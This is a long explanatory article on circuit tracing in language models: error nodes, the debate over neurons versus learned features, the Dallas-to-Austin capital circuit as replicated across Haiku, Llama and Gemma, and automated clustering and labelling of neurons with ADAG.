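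For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the errors back. If an MLP block contributes 3.0 in some direction and the dictionary reproduces only 2.4, an error node supplies the missing 0.6. With such a node at each layer and position, and with attention and normalisation frozen, the activations and logits match the original model's exactly. They would match even if the dictionary were very poor, because larger error nodes would make up the difference. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show what produced the missing 0.6.

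In return, the researcher gets a graph with readable nodes. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote each word's first letter, and these feed a feature for producing "DAG". About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers grouped similar features by hand to produce the short account above.

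### The subject-verb agreement experiment

Arora and colleagues tested whether circuits need learned features. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a grammar benchmark from Marks and colleagues, in which the model has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. The benchmark has four subtasks and pairs every sentence with a version whose subject is switched between singular and plural.

| Subtask | Sentence and verb | Partner and verb |
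|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents / are | The parent / is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers / like | The athlete that the manager / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like / does | The athletes that the managers like / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars / have | The secretary near the cars / has |

For each subtask they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and another 40 to test it. The measure was the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the other form. They scored every unit by attribution, kept the highest-scoring ones, and measured faithfulness and completeness at different circuit sizes. They did this for neurons, for the coordinates of MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, and for features from public sparse autoencoders trained on those three kinds of vector. Circuits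 of autoencoder features could also include the autoencoder's error as a node if it scored high enough.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, which earlier studies had used as their "neurons" when comparing neurons with learned features. Llama's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align useful quantities with individual neurons. Nothing comparable singles out the output coordinates. The MLP's final projection spreads each neuron's contribution over all 4,096 of them, so keeping the effect of one neuron can require keeping thousands of coordinates.

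When Arora and colleagues computed the scores with integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. The difference disappeared when they switched to RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts. About 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's neurons, then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped the autoencoders on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help those on the residual stream. Arora and colleagues found further support in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two open models from Google, using a different set of autoencoders.

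Sentence pairs make the search easier than usual. If a neuron has the same activation for "The parents" and "The parent", the difference and the neuron's score are both zero. For most behaviours nobody can write such pairs, so Arora and colleagues also ran an unpaired version that compared each activation with zero. In this version, a neuron that always fires at the same level can score highly and enter the circuit, even though replacing it with its average would change nothing. Neurons still kept their advantage. In a separate test on edges, circuits kept more than 80% faithfulness with only 10% of the candidate edges.

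### The case against learned features, and a reply

Arora and colleagues also object that learned features require error nodes, unlike neurons, which are the model's own units. They add that training a dictionary of features takes a lot of computation, and that following a model through its training takes even more because its internals keep changing.

They also object that learned features are less clean than their labels suggest. As a dictionary grows, one feature may split into several narrower ones, so what counts as a single concept depends on the dictionary's size. In absorption, a general feature stops firing where a specific one covers the same case. For example, a feature for Texan cities might respond to Houston and Austin but not to Dallas, because Dallas has its own feature. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower when one feature is active than when two are.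 A researcher who relied on the general feature's label would then wrongly conclude that the model had not recognised Dallas as a Texan city.

Defenders of learned features reply that a small circuit is not necessarily readable, since the 200 neurons would be just as faithful if each also had five unrelated functions. They add that singular versus plural is one of the most common distinctions in English. They would expect it to have dedicated neurons even under superposition, so they think a test on rare facts would be more informative.

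The comparison was also with sparse autoencoders, whereas Ameisen and colleagues chose cross-layer transcoders because they found these gave simpler and more readable circuits. They concede that training a transcoder takes a lot of computation, but researchers can then reuse it for every circuit they trace. They also say that the rest of their method works with neurons and can still give useful results, so the disagreement is partly about how much computation to spend.

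A circuit made of neurons needs no error nodes, but describing those neurons can introduce error too. If a researcher labels a neuron "Texas" and ignores its weaker activations on other topics, the explanation is partly wrong. The label doesn't include a measure of this error, whereas an error node records how much the dictionary missed. How much this matters depends on how well short labels fit real neurons.

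### Cammarata's claim that networks are already clean

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of "Zoom In" who now works at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay saying that neuron labels fit well. It reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata counts neuron poles, each of which is one sign of a neuron's activation. Gated MLP blocks allow both positive and negative activations, which push the residual stream in opposite directions. He estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many of these also have minor responses connected with it. About 7% combine two related jobs, and he does not yet understand another 2–4%.

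Cammarata agrees that a neuron can respond to things that look unrelated, but he doubts that superposition is usually the reason. Under superposition, a network puts unrelated concepts in one neuron because they rarely appear together, so the grouping is arbitrary. He thinks most such neurons come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new responses during training that branch off from its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection between these responses would baffle someone who saw only the final neuron.

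He similarly reinterprets the neuron for cats and cars, and now thinks it detects V-shaped contours, which a cat's face and the front of a car share. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a snail's shell. Such examples are more useful than the label because they show that the description excludes some things.

"Zoom In" also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find it, says that researchers took it as the original example of superposition. If the network were storing the car feature there, some later neuron should recover it from those dog neurons. He says that none does, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another circuit in which a feature is spread across neurons and then recovered.

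He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but he now counts 99–100% of them as easily interpretable, with no change in model size or training data. When he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not mix unrelated concepts. This is good evidence against superposition in that network, because a shortage of neurons should cause it. However, InceptionV1 only sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes, and a language model has far more to represent.

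The estimate for Qwen3-32B is weaker evidence, and Cammarata cautions against relying on it too heavily. It depends on which activations are considered weak enough to ignore and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In small samples where he examined strong activations more closely, he estimates that nearer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

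The blogger thezvi rightly points out that the 90% is not directly comparable to the 1.7% from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, although people often compare them. The earlier project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 307,200 neurons. It used one model to write a description of each neuron, then scored the description by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. The 1.7% is the share of neurons that passed on the project's most generous measure. A neuron with one clear job could easily fail if its description was poor.

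Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The model is the same as in 2023, but the tools and the criterion have changed, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from better descriptions and how much from a looser standard.

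IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but says that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The "do it yourself" neuron shows why this is hard to settle. Its history explains how its responses came together, but anyone who finds the neuron in a circuit still has to work out which response is relevant. That is often easy for a single prompt, because the text is available. Predicting what the neuron will do on prompts that nobody has looked at is much harder.

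### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

Researchers can avoid the argument over definitions by testing how well a description predicts a neuron's behaviour. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller MLP blocks, called experts. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron examined. Given that description, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text.

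That test is fairly easy, since most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron, and a description that covered only the neuron's main function would do well. In a second, harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in the activations that a model had estimated from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. So the descriptions capture most of what a neuron does when it fires strongly, but they miss a sizeable part.

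Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations by circuit, meaning by which earlier neurons drove them and which later neurons they affected. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all the causal effect. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, a more modest position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

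These results concern strong activations, so it matters how much the weak ones contribute. When Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each forward pass, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) points out that this result comes from one model and omits an additional expert that processes every token. They calculate that with this expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8%.

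The group then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This is a blog post by a little-known group, and a count of neurons doesn't show whether each one has a clear meaning. If the figures are right, a full account of one token in a large model would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. The grammar circuit could be so small because it had to explain only one choice between two verbs.

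Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and in both cases it adds "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, although this figure depends on their tool for translating a neuron's output into words. A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs can therefore still have a clear role in producing an answer.

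Trained tools keep some advantage in practical use. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also cover only the MLP blocks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts that researchers will end up with several tools, because MLP blocks are already fairly sparse while the residual stream and attention will each need their own method.

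Even a complete set of good labels might not be enough. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects could mean something quite different when it fires with another neuron, which a list of single-neuron descriptions would not show. Learned features can also combine, so they have the same weakness. It is therefore useful that Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas question with learned features, while Arora and colleagues traced it with neurons. The two groups used different models, but a step that appears with both kinds of node is unlikely to be a product of the dictionary of learned features.

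## The circuit from Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Even a pruned graph is too large to read node by node, so they gave each important feature a short label based on the texts on which it fires, then grouped features with related meanings and similar roles in the graph into "supernodes".

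The "capital" supernode contains features that represent the word in the prompt, while the "say a capital" supernode contains features that push the model to name a capital city next. In the graph, "capital" promotes "say a capital", which promotes "say Austin", a group of features for producing that word. "Say Austin" also gets input from the "Texas" group, which gets input from "Dallas". Shortly before the output, the model therefore combines information about the state with information about the kind of answer needed. The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

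### Inhibiting one group at a time

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested it in the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, fixing each feature at a negative multiple of its original activation. With a multiplier of −2, a feature with an activation of 3 would go to −6. Features never have negative activations on their own, so this does more than switch them off; it also counteracts any other features that push in the same direction. That helps when the researchers have found only some of the features for a concept, but a large negative value can put the model into a state that no real text would produce.

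Inhibiting the "Dallas" features lowered the activations of the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "capital" features lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. If the interventions had simply damaged the model, all the groups would probably have weakened.

Inhibiting "Dallas" made Haiku name the capitals of other states. The two-step account predicts this, because the model still has the information that it should name a state capital but no longer has the information about which state. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku continue with something other than a capital.

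Some of the agreement between the graph and the measured activations is automatic, because the researchers hold the features before a chosen layer at fixed values. For example, if they inhibit "Dallas" up to layer 10, a "Texas" feature in layer 8 has to change by the amount the graph predicts, but a "say Austin" feature in layer 20 might not fall. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat the effects on the model's output as the most important evidence. They also chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not redraw a group to fit the results.

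### Swapping Texas for other places

A more demanding test is to replace the Texas features with those of another state. Lindsey and colleagues found such features by tracing a second prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". Its graph had the same layout, with "California" and "say Sacramento" in place of "Texas" and "say Austin". They then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

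The Sacramento result is stronger evidence than the inhibition results because the two-step account predicts a particular city, not just some change in the answer. It also shows that the rest of the circuit kept working. California features on their own could plausibly promote Los Angeles or San Francisco, which are much better known than Sacramento. The model's choice of the capital suggests that the "say a capital" features, which the experiment did not modify, still influenced the answer.

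The researchers made similar swaps with other places, including some outside the United States. When the new features did not represent a U.S. state, they had to inject them more strongly to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism that the original prompt activated. Another possible reason is that the prompt still asks about a "state", so features for that word may still promote the capitals of U.S. states, and overcoming them may take a stronger injection.

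### Finding the circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct

Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with neurons as the nodes. They wrote 50 questions about state capitals in the same style, including "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Because this is a chat model, they gave it each question as a user message, left the system message empty, and began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the next token should be the answer.

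They traced each question separately with RelP, using the five highest logits as the target and the 0.5% cut-off. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand, each in a different layer, from layer 2 to layer 23. These neurons had appeared at many token positions in the circuits for every dataset traced. Because they were always active, they reveal little about what distinguishes Dallas from Oakland.

Neurons like these pass the cut-off because the method compares each activation with zero instead of the neuron's average activation. Excluding them makes the circuit easier to interpret, but the remaining neurons account for only the part of the five logits that is specific to the question.

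For the Dallas question, the tracing left 257 neurons, less than 0.06% of the model's neurons. Arora and colleagues then picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups. The descriptions came from an earlier project at Transluce, the research organisation where they work. In that project, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron, and the researchers kept the one that best predicted its activations. A later paper by the same team automates the sorting.

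In the table below, "L23/N8079−" means neuron 8079 in layer 23, when its activation is negative. Layers run from 0 to 31.

| Group | Number of neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | L0/N12136− (mainly Houston), L5/N8659+ (various places in Texas) |
| Texas | 2 | L6/N10965−, L21/N3093+ |
| State | 6 | L0/N9296− (English only), L2/N5246+ (several languages), L19/N4478+ (statehood) |
| Capital | 6 | L3/N14335− (English only), L4/N13489− (several languages), L19/N2520− (Washington, D.C.) |
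| Say a capital | 4 | L23/N8079−, L21/N4924−, L17/N3663+ (descriptions all mention "capital") |
| Say Austin | 3 | L30/N8371+ (words ending in "un"), L31/N4876+, L31/N6705+ |

The neurons' layers roughly follow the order of the proposed steps. The "Dallas" neurons are in layers 0 and 5, the "Texas" neurons in layers 6 and 21, the "say a capital" neurons between layers 17 and 23, and the "say Austin" neurons in the last two layers.

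The group names describe the neurons only loosely. Neither of the two "Dallas" neurons is specific to Dallas, and one responds to places all over Texas. Such a neuron already partly identifies Dallas as a place in Texas, so the line between the "Dallas" and "Texas" groups is somewhat arbitrary. Similarly, a neuron for words ending in "un" can help produce "Austin" without representing the city.

The six groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. Arora and colleagues call this striking because the model and the units are different. The match in names is less impressive because they already knew the earlier categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand. The effects of changing the activations in each group are better evidence.

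### Steering the six groups

Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a single factor between −4 and 4 and recorded the most likely next tokens. This range allows quite strong interventions.

Intervening on five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' supposed roles. When the researchers suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, for example, Llama answered with the capitals of other states. They chose the factor separately for each group, which made it easier to find a setting that changed the answer but doesn't explain why the new answers were of the right kind. Suppressing two arbitrary neurons strongly enough might well change the answer, but there is no reason to expect the new one to be another state's capital.

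Unlike steering the other groups, steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. This is a little surprising, since the word "state" distinguishes the question from one about the country containing Dallas, where the answer would be Washington. The model may tend to name a state capital whenever a question mentions "capital" and an American city, or neurons outside the group of six may also represent the word. Steering may also have shifted the probabilities of the answers without changing which was most likely. The result does show that a group can have a high attribution score and a sensible label without the answer depending on it in a simple way.

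This kind of steering can't reproduce the swap done in Haiku. It multiplies existing neuron activations, so it can weaken Texas but can't introduce California. The prediction for Llama was therefore only that the model would name some other capital, not "Sacramento" specifically.

### One neuron across 50 questions

The group tests used only the Dallas question. To test whether part of the circuit plays the same role in other questions, Arora and colleagues steered one neuron on all 50 questions. They chose L23/N8079−, the "say a capital" neuron with the highest attribution. Its automatic description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals".

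They used nine factors, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. For each question and factor, they measured the probabilities of three answers: the capital, the state, and the city named in the question. For Dallas, these are "Austin", "Texas" and "Dallas".

Steering this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of the questions, which is a large effect for one neuron out of about 459,000. The interventions were also milder than those on the groups, because the researchers never used a negative factor, which would have reversed the neuron's usual effect. However, the top answer could still have stayed the same in many questions, and for these the model may rely more on the other "say a capital" neurons.

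### Which result supports which step

In the two-step account, the model goes from the city to the state, and then from the state to the capital. The "Texas" neurons are evidence for the first step. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still named a capital, but not Texas's. If the model had used only a direct association between Dallas and Austin, suppressing "Texas" should not have changed the answer in this way.

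L23/N8079− is evidence for the step from state to capital. When it was steered, the answer was still about the right state but was no longer a capital. The model evidently had the state's name available and needed this neuron, among others, to get from there to the city. Arora and colleagues draw the same conclusion. The evidence for this step is broader because it comes from 50 questions, whereas they tested the "Texas" neurons on only one.

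A calculation shows how both results could come about. Suppose the "Texas" group adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and 3.5 to the logit of "Texas", and the "say a capital" group adds 2 to the logit of every state capital. "Austin" then gets 5, "Texas" gets 3.5 and "Sacramento" gets 2, so the model answers "Austin". Without the "say a capital" group, "Austin" falls to 3 and the model answers "Texas", which still has 3.5. If the researcher instead multiplies the "Texas" group by −1, "Austin" falls to −1 and "Texas" to −3.5, so the model answers "Sacramento" or another capital with a logit of 2.

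The same example shows why a negative factor can be useful. Setting the "Texas" group to zero would leave "Austin" and "Sacramento" tied at 2. Any small preference for "Austin" elsewhere in the model, such as a direct association with "Dallas", would then keep it in first place, even though the "Texas" group had produced most of its lead.

In this example, one group favours words connected with Texas, another favours capitals, and "Austin" is the word that both favour, so no part of the model has to look up the capital of Texas. The real circuits are more complicated, with a "say Austin" group that draws on both. Still, the steering results fit this picture about as well as one in which the model retrieves the capital of Texas as a separate fact. Because these experiments don't settle how the model combines the information, "the step from state to capital" is best read as describing only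 what information it combines.

### The circuit-tracer library

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the original experiment, but they can use the method on open models. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library for this purpose, along with a website, Neuronpedia, where people can make and explore attribution graphs without writing code. Two participants in the company's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the library.

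*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library for tracing feature circuits. The user supplies a model, a set of transcoders for its MLP blocks, and a single prompt. By default, the library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer already make up 95% of the probability. It then prunes and displays the resulting graph, so that the user can read the texts on which each feature fires, label features and group them into supernodes. The user can also set features to new values and see how the output changes. The library works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open tools for tracing feature circuits stopped at about 2 billion and required a whole dataset for each behaviour.

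One of their demonstrations repeats the Dallas study in Gemma 2 2B, using cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million features. The graph for the Dallas prompt contained Texas features, and the graph for the corresponding Oakland prompt contained California features. At the position of "Dallas", and only in layers 16 to 21, the researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. The most likely tokens changed as follows.

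| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
| the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

Before the intervention, "Sacramento" was not among the top five tokens, so its probability was at most 0.036, about a twelfth of the probability of "Austin". Afterwards, it was 3.5 times as likely as "Austin". The logit difference between the two therefore moved by at least 3.7 in favour of "Sacramento".

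The main result matches Haiku's but is less clear-cut. Gemma 2 2B is a fairly weak model and gave "Austin" a probability below 50% even before the intervention. The second most likely output after the swap, "San", could be the start of San Francisco or San Diego, which are in California but are not its capital, or of San Antonio, which is in Texas. A factor of 10 is also a very strong intervention, so the experiment is better evidence that California features can take over the role of Texas features than of how large that role normally is.

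Hanna and colleagues give two slightly different wordings of the prompt. Their description of the experiment uses "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the probabilities above appear under the heading "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The two mean the same thing, and the difference is unlikely to affect the conclusion, but the exact probabilities in a repeat of the experiment will probably depend on which wording is used.

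### Where the steps take place in Gemma

The public version of the Dallas graph in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* uses different dictionaries: per-layer transcoders that Google DeepMind trained. As expected with such transcoders, several features in different layers represent Texas. The grouping that Hanna and colleagues link to has six, in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20, all at the position of "Dallas". The four features for capital cities or for naming a capital are all at the last word of the prompt, "is".

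Gemma therefore seems to identify the state at the position of the city's name. Attention then has to carry this information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. One of the six Texas features, in layer 20, also appears in the graph at "is", which fits this account. However, the library holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph can't show why an attention head attended to "Dallas".

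The saved graph also includes groups for "capital" and "state", like the circuits in Haiku and Llama. Another group, which has no counterpart among the six in Llama, consists of two features for a preposition followed by a place name. These features are active at "is" and may help the model continue with a place of some kind.

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia's version of the tool, reviewed these and other replications in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma 2 2B first activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and that it also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin, as Haiku does. Across the behaviours they studied, they found that the replications gave generally sensible graphs but left some components without an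 interpretation. They also report that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits at all.

### Steering on Neuronpedia

In the same month, Neuronpedia added a way to steer features and supernodes directly from a graph. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, demonstrated this on the Dallas circuit. When he suppressed the "capital" group, the model output "Texas". When he suppressed the "Texas" group, it output "Albany", the capital of New York. When he added a California feature that was not in the original graph, it output "Sacramento".

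These results agree well with those from the other two models. Suppressing "Texas" produced the capital of another state, as it did in Llama, and suppressing "capital" produced the name of the state, as steering L23/N8079− did for most of the 50 questions. The answer "Albany" also helps to rule out the possibility that the California swaps worked only because a model defaults to Sacramento, the capital of the most populous state, when it loses the information about Texas. If that were so, Lin should have got "Sacramento" by suppressing "Texas" alone.

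Lin says such tests are fairly strong evidence for the proposed circuit but don't prove it correct. They are single demonstrations, with strengths the user selects, and he does not report how often other settings would have failed. By then Neuronpedia could also make graphs for Qwen3 4B, an open model from Alibaba, but users could not yet steer that model.

Not all the replications are independent of the original study. Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who led Anthropic's work on circuit tracing, co-wrote the paper on the library, and the experiments in Gemma use the same method and largely the same prompts. The Gemma experiments mainly show that the result isn't limited to Haiku or to Anthropic's private tools. The work by Arora and colleagues is more independent, because they work at other institutions and used neurons instead of learned features, with a different method of attribution.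 They also began with Dallas, though, and only the test of L23/N8079− covers a larger set of questions.

All these studies also relied on people to decide which features or neurons belonged together and what to call them. Hanna and colleagues call this work highly manual and see it as an obstacle to combining the circuits for many prompts into an account of how a model does a whole task.

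## Grouping and describing the parts automatically

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that a researcher needs one to two hours to sort and label the nodes of one attribution graph by hand. At that rate, the 50 capital questions would take 50 to 100 hours, and the 10,000 addition prompts at least five working years.

Sorting by hand also means that the sorter's expectations can influence the groups. This is a concern for the hand-made Dallas groups, because any few hundred neurons that matter to a question about a Texan city will probably include some that respond to places in Texas. Someone who expects a Texas step will pick those and may overlook neurons that suggest another mechanism. Steering can then show that the chosen neurons matter, but not that they give a better explanation than a different selection would.

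ADAG, a pipeline from the same team, traces the circuits, sorts the neurons into groups and labels the groups without a person inspecting each neuron.

### Attribution profiles

People usually label a neuron by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly and the tokens its output directly promotes. Arora and colleagues argue that this evidence is too local, because a neuron may fire in response to something much earlier in the text and affect a prediction much later. They measured which earlier tokens contributed to the activations of 128 neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ordinary web text. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. In a similar test of outputs, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position more than half the time.

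ADAG therefore describes each neuron by an attribution profile, which has two lists of scores for each prompt. One list gives how much each input token drove the neuron, and the other gives how much the neuron moved each of the top logits. Both lists use the attribution scores from earlier. In the toy Dallas network, the Texas neuron's input scores are 1.32 for "Dallas" and 0.44 for "state", and its output score for "Austin" is 2.64. If the neuron also fed the "Texas" logit with a weight of 2, its output score for "Texas" would be 3.52.

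### Sorting neurons by their profiles

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG takes the cosine of the angle between their input profiles and does the same for their output profiles. The cosine is 1 if two profiles have the same proportions, even if one neuron is much stronger, and −1 if they are exact opposites. ADAG sets negative cosines to zero and combines the two numbers, *a* and *b*, in a harmonic mean:

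similarity = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

Unlike an ordinary average, the harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are high. Suppose another neuron responds only to "Dallas" and lowers the logits of "Austin" and "Texas" in the same proportions in which the Texas neuron raises them. The input cosine is 0.95 and the output cosine is −1. An ordinary average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would give a similarity of about 0.49, but the harmonic mean gives 0. This keeps the two neurons in separate groups, which is useful because their effects would largely cancel out if they were steered together.

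ADAG averages the similarity between two neurons over the prompts in which both appear in the circuit. Two neurons that appear together in only one of the 50 questions can therefore score as high as two that appear together in all of them. This lets neurons for a single state form a group, but the evidence for the group may come from one prompt.

The pairwise similarities form a matrix *S*, which one can picture as a network with stronger links between more similar neurons. Spectral clustering divides the network into *k* groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It computes the matrix

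*L* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *S* *D*^(−1/2)

where *D* is a diagonal matrix that holds each neuron's total similarity to all the others. The eigenvectors with the *k* smallest eigenvalues give each neuron *k* coordinates, and closely linked neurons get similar coordinates. A standard algorithm, k-means, then assigns the neurons to *k* clusters.

Arora and colleagues compared several versions of this procedure on the capital questions. With 64 clusters, their version almost never grouped neurons with entirely opposite output effects, while k-means applied directly to the profiles did so for 10.3% of pairs. Their clusters were also much more even in size, but the silhouette score, which measures how well separated clusters are on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.19, so many neurons could almost as easily have gone into a neighbouring cluster.

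Comparing neurons only by input tokens and output logits can hide intermediate steps. Suppose a neuron responds to "Dallas" and affects the output only by feeding the Texas neuron. It raises "Austin" and "Texas" in the same proportions as the Texas neuron does, so the output cosine is 1. The input cosine is 0.95, for a similarity of 0.97. ADAG would probably put both neurons in one cluster, although one feeds the other and researchers wanted to see the step between them. In the real results, the relevant cluster is labeled "Dallas Texas", and none of the clusters tested on the Dallas question has a label for Texas alone.

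### Writing and scoring descriptions

After forming its clusters, ADAG describes what drives each one and how it affects the output. As with Transluce's descriptions of single neurons, a language model, the explainer, proposes several candidates and ADAG keeps the one that predicts best. For inputs, the explainer receives the questions with the most influential tokens highlighted. A second model, the simulator, then predicts every token's score from the description and the questions without highlighting. The description's grade is the correlation between the predicted and actual scores, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description is no help. For outputs, the simulator predicts how much the cluster raises or lowers each possible next token, on a scale from −10 to 10.

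Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight hand-made groups for the Dallas question (the six described earlier plus "location" and "say a location"). For inputs, the mean correlation was 0.774 for the model's descriptions and 0.779 for the expert's. For outputs, the model's descriptions did much better, with 0.812 against 0.648, and the gap was largest for the "Dallas" and "state" groups. The expert did better on the inputs of "say Austin", with 0.665 against 0.437.

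The comparison somewhat favors the model. Its score for each group is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same measure used in the comparison, and the paper reports no such selection for the expert. The explainer and the simulator also see the same questions, so a description can score well by listing particular cities. Still, the result suggests that automating the description step loses little.

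The short labels are less reliable. A third model condenses the input and output descriptions into one to three words, and these labels are not scored. Two tables in the paper give different labels to the same clusters. Cluster 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one and "state tokens" in the other, and cluster 51 is "not[Warwick geography]" in one and "not[factual answers]" in the other, where "not" means that the cluster suppresses what is in the brackets. Some of the underlying descriptions are also odd. For example, the input description for "Dallas Texas" mentions Virginia Beach and "hard drinks".

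Expectations can influence this stage too. The instructions to the labelling model include a worked example in which a cluster that responds to "Dallas" and promotes Texan places gets the label "Texas". This makes the label "Dallas Texas" weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The example can't have affected which neurons were grouped together, because the clustering doesn't use labels.

### Removing one cluster at a time

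A better test is to set all of a cluster's neurons to zero and see how the answer changes. Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on the capital questions with 64 clusters and reported how removing each of 25 clusters affected the answer to the Dallas question. The most informative results were as follows.

| Cluster removed | "Austin" | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | |
| Capital city first token | at most 0.2% | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
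| Dallas Texas | 52.7% | Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| Capital city initiation | 87.9% | Texas 9.3% |
| not[southern capitals] | 98.4% | Texas 1.2% |

Removing the main capital cluster made the model name the state, as steering a single "say a capital" neuron had done for most of the 50 questions. Removing "Dallas Texas" moved probability to other places, including "Atlanta", another state's capital, and "Oklahoma", which may be the start of Oklahoma City, also a state capital. "Austin" still remained the most likely answer, possibly because setting neurons to zero is a milder intervention than multiplying them by negative factors, as the team had done with the hand-made groups. A direct association between Dallas and Austin may also have survived.

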